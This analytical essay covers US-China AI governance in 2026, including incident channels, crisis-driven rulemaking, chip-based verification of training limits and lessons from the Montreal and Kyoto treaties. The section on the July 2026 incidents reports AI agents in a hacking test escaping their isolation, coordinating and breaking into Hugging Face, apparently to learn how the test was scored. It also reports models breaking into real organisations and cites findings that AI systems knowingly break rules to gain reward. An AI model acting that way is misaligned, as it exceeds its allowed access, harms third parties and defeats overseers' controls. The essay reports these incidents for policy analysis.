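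The closest thing to a Chinese explanation comes from Li Yan, who heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at CICIR, the think tank with links to China's security ministry. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, written after the September meeting, Li calls the competition a prisoner's dilemma. Li argues that as calls to slow down grow louder, everyone moves faster, and nobody will pause alone for fear of losing ground in computing, military AI or industrial standards. Li also raises the possibility of the two countries jointly controlling the pace of development. This doesn't commit the government to anything, but it suggests that a joint limit can be discussed in Beijing, as it can in parts of Washington.

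### Deadlock or a first step

Warnings are easier to agree on than limits because a government can benefit from giving a warning even if its rival never does the same. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally damages a Chinese network, and China is certain to trace the damage to the US. Without a warning, there would be a 10 per cent chance of a confrontation in which each side loses 100. A prompt warning would reduce that chance to 2 per cent. This would cut the expected American loss from 10 to 2, so the US should give the warning as long as it would lose less than 8 from embarrassment and revealed secrets.

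But if China has only a 20 per cent chance of tracing the damage, silence has an expected loss of 2 (0.2 × 0.1 × 100), the same as a warning, so the US gains nothing by warning. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how each government could sincerely support the channel and still never use it for accidents it expected to hide.

A government that slows down loses part of its position immediately, while most of the benefit depends on what its rival does. The two governments agreed to measures that required them to give up little and avoided those that required them to give up a lot. The deadlock view predicts this, and the trust-building view predicts nearly the same thing for the first year. Suppose this year's results had a 90 per cent chance of occurring if the deadlock view is right and a 95 per cent chance if the trust-building view is right. Someone who initially considered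 the two views equally likely should then raise the probability of the trust-building view only to about 51 per cent.

The results count against stronger versions of both views. The two governments agreed to talk during a dispute over chips, so rivalry has not prevented all cooperation on AI. But trust has not grown steadily from one promise to the next. The 2024 understanding led to no further progress until Mythos frightened officials, and in November the US announced a new restriction while preparing for new talks.

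Later conduct could tell the two views apart more clearly:

- One government might report an accident that the other had not noticed. If this had a 10 per cent chance of happening under deadlock and a 40 per cent chance if trust were growing, a single report would raise even odds to 80 per cent.
- Beijing might confirm Bessent's military understanding in writing, and the two armed forces might agree on which operations it covers. If neither happens after several more meetings, the understanding was probably a talking point.
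- The dialogue might continue through a serious quarrel, perhaps over tariffs when the truce ends. If either side suspends it to punish the other, that side values it less as protection against accidents than as a favour it can withdraw.
- Washington might offer access to chips in return for a limit on Chinese development. If Beijing accepted, the main obstacle would have been the price, not a lack of trust or a belief that restraint is always irrational.

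If China's aim is to catch up, as in the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, more meetings alone would not persuade it to stop. This last case is easy to overlook because both views focus on whether the rivals can believe each other.

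## Whether accidents or verification can change the incentives

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed on measures that required little of them and avoided more demanding ones. A serious accident might change this by making inaction look worse than restraint. Better verification, meaning ways to check compliance without relying on trust, might let each government hold back without fearing that its rival is cheating.

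### The argument from disaster

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules on AI may become possible only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse, misuse of autonomous weapons or the loss of control over an AI system. In ordinary times, companies and ministries have many chances to block a rule they dislike. After a very visible disaster, leaders see more risk in doing nothing, and a few officials can often decide quickly. Opposition recovers once attention moves on, so Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to have rules ready before a crisis.

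Whether lasting rules come out of a crisis depends, in their view, on four conditions:

- Framing: people see the event as a danger to everyone, rather than an isolated failure.
- Legitimate authority: somebody whose decisions others accept can act fast.
- Existing channels: laws, forums or emergency procedures are already there to turn decisions into action.
- Aligned incentives: enough of the important parties gain from the new rules to keep them after the emergency.

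Chernobyl is their best example of a disaster that overcame rivalry. The Soviet reactor exploded in 1986, during the Cold War, and governments then adopted binding nuclear safety conventions that East-West tension had blocked. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave them a place to negotiate, and nobody could ignore the threat to human life across borders. But the two conventions adopted within five months covered reporting accidents and providing help afterward. Neither limited which reactors a country could build. So Chernobyl is better evidence that a disaster can lead governments to set up a channel for reporting incidents than that it can lead them to slow development.

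Wilkinson and colleagues examine three other crises in more detail:

| Crisis | Damage | What followed | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial crisis, 2007–08** | Over $2 trillion in lost asset value | A new Financial Stability Board and stricter capital rules for banks | All major economies suffered at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers they needed |
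| **WannaCry, 2017** | Malicious software infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | Stronger cyber authorities in Britain, but few international rules | Experts had authority at home, while no international body had jurisdiction |
| **COVID-19** | More than 7 million officially recorded deaths | Separate national responses and a weak Pandemic Agreement | Governments disputed the origin, politicians fought over the science, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything |

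COVID-19 suggests that even a severe disaster may not be enough by itself to make governments cooperate. It was by far the deadliest of the three crises, with estimates of excess deaths between 19 and 36 million, but it led to very little binding cooperation. The financial crisis led to the most, but poorer countries had little say in the new banking rules even though the crisis had hurt them too. Countries without a frontier AI industry could easily have as little say in rules on AI.

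### What the cases cannot show

Wilkinson and colleagues chose the three cases for their variety, with one interventionist response, one networked and one improvised. The cases can illustrate how a crisis leads to rules, but not how often it does. They also can't show that a crisis is necessary, because all three are crises. Testing that would require comparing them with agreements that governments reached without a crisis.

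Three cases are also too few to test four conditions. Wilkinson and colleagues use a somewhat different list when they sum up the financial crisis: equal harm to all, existing institutions, a clear understanding of the cause and concentrated authority. Both lists are sensible, but anyone who can change the list afterwards can explain almost any outcome. The argument would be more convincing if it had correctly predicted an outcome in advance.

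Another weakness of the comparison with banking is that no government gained a military advantage from having fragile banks, so after 2008 governments mostly wanted the same thing. An AI disaster could make governments take loss of control more seriously without reducing the advantage of developing advanced AI first. If an American system caused a disaster in China, Beijing might conclude that it needed stronger AI of its own.

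The disaster would also have to be bad enough to frighten governments, yet leave them able to negotiate afterwards. If superintelligence permanently escaped human control, as some people fear it could, governments couldn't rely on learning from the accident.

### The incidents of 2026

An incident in July 2026 partly tested whether accidents can change these incentives. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR, which investigated the attack, reported in August that about 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but had found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI took four more days to find that its own agents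 were probably responsible.

Anthropic had problems similar to OpenAI's. At the end of July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. A malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on incidents in July by METR, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when this helps them earn a reward in training.

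These incidents and the June intrusion into an Australian health data portal show that AI agents can take unauthorised actions outside their developer's systems, and that the developer may notice late. The companies could still shut the agents down, so the incidents do not show a permanent loss of control.

Governments took several steps in the following months, but it would be a mistake to credit the incidents with all of them:

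| Response | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|
| Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September | Direct, since the inquiry concerns the Hugging Face attack |
| The Federal Trade Commission investigated several AI companies | Weak at first, since Axios reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role |
| The US and China announced an incident channel in September | Partial at most, since American officials were already discussing one by May |
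| Six technology companies signed the White House accord in September | Probably indirect, through the public argument about slowing down |
| The EU gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August | None, since the EU had set the date in 2024 |

The incidents most clearly affected the companies themselves, which paused some of their work. The Hugging Face attack also contributed to Amodei's call for slower development. That call may have helped bring about the voluntary White House accord seventeen days later, although Trump had rejected new guardrails in between. By the end of November the incidents had not led to a binding federal law on frontier AI or an international limit on its development.

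The four conditions help explain why. Most people could see the July attack as one company's security failure, and Chinese state television could present the Australian case as an American one. METR could investigate but had no power to order changes. Governments had no international body for AI comparable to the one that helped after Chernobyl, and Australia has no authority over how an American company trains its agents. The White House and Beijing both still wanted a strong AI industry.

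Wilkinson and colleagues published their argument in March, before these incidents, and were writing about much larger shocks, so the incidents do not refute it. But if every accident that fails to produce rules counts as too small, no accident could ever refute the argument. A fairer reading is that moderately serious accidents make companies more careful and get governments talking, while the effect of a much worse one is unknown.

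Preparation seems worthwhile on either view. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting agreements in advance, and cite the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases. An American-led draft was ready years before it had enough support, so governments could act quickly when the politics changed. Diplomats could draft an AI treaty in the same way, but engineers would also have to develop ways to verify compliance, which could take much longer than writing the text.

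### How reliable the checks must be

Verification changes incentives by making cheating less profitable. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, each state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone and 1 if both race. Suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a cheat early enough for the other state to start racing too. Cheating is then worth

4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*,

which is less than 3 if *d* is above one third. Fairly poor inspections would be enough. But if racing alone is worth 10, cheating is worth 10 − 9*d*, and *d* has to be above 78 per cent. Someone who expects the winner to dominate the world therefore needs much better inspections than someone who expects a modest commercial lead.

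Verification needs to be fast as well as accurate. If a government or company could gain a decisive advantage within three months of breaking an agreement, an inspection that revealed the violation after six months would come too late to prevent it.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the inspection of specialised AI chips into three tasks:

1. Inspectors have to make sure that chips in monitored data centres are not doing forbidden work.
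2. They have to follow new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre.
3. They have to find existing chips that somebody has hidden.

Koopmanschap and Barten think the first task is technically feasible because inspectors could cut the power to a data centre as a last resort. The second is feasible for now because very few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips.

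Hidden chips are the weak point of verification. A data centre with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software for analysing satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

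Whether small sites matter depends on what the agreement forbids. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training any model with more than a certain number of calculations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the most permissive. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach these limits, assuming that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's theoretical maximum:

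| Hidden chips | How visible the site is | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | Fits in a container | 10 months | 8 years | About 800 years |
| **1,000** | Looks like an ordinary building | 1 month | 10 months | 79 years |
| **10,000** | Satellites can usually find it | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| **100,000** | Difficult to hide | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

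Existing methods could therefore enforce the most permissive limit reasonably well, because a site that could break it within a year would be very large. They could not reliably enforce the strictest limit, which someone could break in a month in an ordinary-looking building. A cheater could also connect several small sites instead of building a large one. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

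There may be enough untraced chips to matter for verification. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses, but inspectors could not assume so.

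Checks on known data centres would still be useful. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that they could stop developers from using forbidden methods on monitored chips, which under most plausible agreements would include those in all the largest data centres. A developer that cheated would have much less computing power than an open competitor has today.

### Why inspections threaten secrets

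Governments also have to accept the inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, describes how the conflict between transparency and security has hindered inspections. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors might learn companies' trade secrets.

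An inspector verifying an AI agreement could copy a model. A list of every data centre would also show a rival what to attack, so an army that depends on AI chips would not want to reveal where all of them are.

Proving that something exists is also much easier than proving that it does not. China could show American inspectors a data centre and prove what its chips were doing, but it could not as easily prove that no other team was training a forbidden model elsewhere. Inspectors can reduce this uncertainty by accounting for as many chips as possible, because chips with a known use are not available to a secret project.

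Cryptography might reduce the conflict over secrets. Harack and colleagues describe a system that would work roughly like this:

1. Equipment in a developer's data centre makes a short code from the data in each computation. The code does not reveal the data, but it would not match if anyone changed them.
2. The developer keeps the data and gives the other side only the codes.
3. Later, the developer takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
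4. Computers there confirm that the data match the codes, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result.

Without seeing a Chinese company's model, the Americans could thus learn whether the company had exceeded a training limit. Both sides would still have to inspect the equipment to make sure no computation bypassed it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops one version of the first step, in which the other side records a code and a time for all data that enters or leaves the data centre.

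### What inspectors can check today

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 which agreements governments could verify immediately and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Verifiable immediately | Verifiable after five years |
|---|---|---|
| **Share knowledge of AI risks** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| **Share AI chips** | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
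| **Pool resources for a common goal** | Yes | Yes |
| **Detect and respond to AI emergencies** | No | Maybe |
| **Regulate computing in data centres** | No | Yes |
| **Regulate AI weapons** | Very limited | Limited |

A slowdown of frontier development belongs in the fifth row, so no government could have relied on one when the report came out. Bessent says Trump and Xi reached an understanding on human control of military operations. That understanding belongs in the last row, where the prospects are worst, because armies are unlikely to let foreigners examine the software in their weapons.

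The five-year estimates are fairly robust because Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train models across many small data centres. But they also assumed serious effort and say AI computing will remain largely unverifiable without the political will to build the equipment.

Some parts of verification are ready now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres as "currently deployable", though they need many inspectors and can't provide continuous monitoring. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which several organisations ran agreed tests on private data without revealing their data to one another. It used security features that some leading AI chips already have. Harack thinks this approach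 is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to withstand a determined attempt by the US or China to break it.

Equipment outside the chips could become available sooner than new features inside them. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install network monitors in as little as several months of focused work. Changing the chips would take several years, and neither government could easily confirm that a finished chip contained no hidden functions.

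Checks on exported chips could give governments some practice at verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses a method that measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted computer. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds must be within about 750 kilometres of that computer. This exposes much less than an inspector's visit would, but it doesn't show what the chip is doing. Beijing would also be unlikely to see the method as a step towards an agreement if Washington used it only to enforce export controls.

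Governments may hesitate to fund verification research until an agreement looks likely, but an agreement looks unlikely because nobody can verify it. This problem is easier to solve than most in AI governance, because the US or Chinese government could fund the research now without slowing down any developer or trusting the other government. It would lose only some money if no agreement followed.

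### Why Montreal worked and Kyoto did not

Verification doesn't help if a government would rather not have the agreement at all. Two environmental treaties show how much governments' willingness to take part matters. Every country eventually joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, but the US never ratified it and Canada withdrew.

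In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared American estimates for the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. The US expected Montreal to cost $21 billion and bring benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths. It would have gained about $1.3 trillion even by acting alone. For Kyoto, the estimates were $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Later research has generally found climate change to be more harmful than economists thought then, but American politicians at the time were working with figures like these.

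The US therefore did best by cutting ozone-depleting chemicals whatever other countries did, so it faced no prisoner's dilemma. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, would have cost it a lot while China and India had no binding emissions limits, and much of the benefit would have gone to other countries and later generations.

| | Montreal | Kyoto | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to the US** | Far above the cost | Below the cost, on estimates of the time | Depends on the risk of catastrophe |
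| **Substitutes** | Companies could develop them at moderate cost | Few were cheap enough in 1997 | Weaker or specialised systems, but nothing equally capable |
| **Main producers** | A few chemical companies | Most of the economy | A few developers and chip makers |
| **Trade measures** | Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty | None against outsiders | Possible through chips |
| **Side payments** | A fund for developing countries | Mostly credits for cutting emissions in poorer countries | None agreed |

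AI has few producers, as in the Montreal case, and no good substitute, as in the Kyoto case. The cost and benefit row is the hardest to fill in. A government that sees a high risk of losing control would gain from restraint even if it had to act partly alone, as the US did with ozone. A government that thinks the risk is tiny would see a treaty much as American senators saw Kyoto, as a large sacrifice that would mostly help others.

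Companies' interests widened the difference. DuPont, the leading American producer of the ozone-destroying chemicals, could hope to sell their replacements. A frontier AI developer could sell more of its existing models during a slowdown, but its investors have put in money expecting much better ones.

Cheating was also easier to detect under Montreal. In 2018, scientists measuring the air found that emissions of one banned chemical had risen, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. Secret AI training releases nothing that a distant instrument could identify in this way.

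### Penalties and payments

The Montreal Protocol's trade limits made it costly for countries to stay out. Suppose a country saves 4 by not joining a treaty but loses 1 in trade for each of its ten main partners that has joined. It is better off staying out if only three have joined, but should join if five have. Once enough countries are members, the rest have a reason to join, and the members rarely have to impose the limits.

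Chips could play this role in an AI agreement, because the chips needed to train frontier models come from suppliers in very few places. The threat of losing access to them would probably work on most middle powers. It would work less well on China, which the US already denies its best chips and which is building its own chip industry. In principle, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could also pressure the US, but they are unlikely to because they depend so much on American protection.

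Montreal also paid countries to take part. Developing countries got extra time to comply, and in 1990 the richer members created a fund to help them switch to substitutes. China and India joined within two years. Kyoto was less successful at this because its credits rewarded individual projects in developing countries without requiring those countries to limit their total emissions.

The model by Roussel and colleagues suggests roughly what an AI leader could achieve by paying a follower to pause. In the example with a capability gap of 0.2 and a catastrophe 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, the follower loses 0.06 by pausing instead of racing, and the leader gains 0.40. Any payment between those two amounts would make both better off, if they valued it equally and could verify the pause.

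But some forms of compensation would reduce the leader's advantage. Advanced chips would help the follower train stronger models, while medicines or access to markets would not. In the same model, suppose the leader gives up enough chips to reduce the gap from 0.2 to 0.05. Both states then do better by pausing if the other pauses, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.62, compared with 0.48 when it paused and the follower raced. If trust failed and both raced, the leader would get only 0.15. A government that offered chips for restraint would therefore want reliable inspections in place before delivering the chips.
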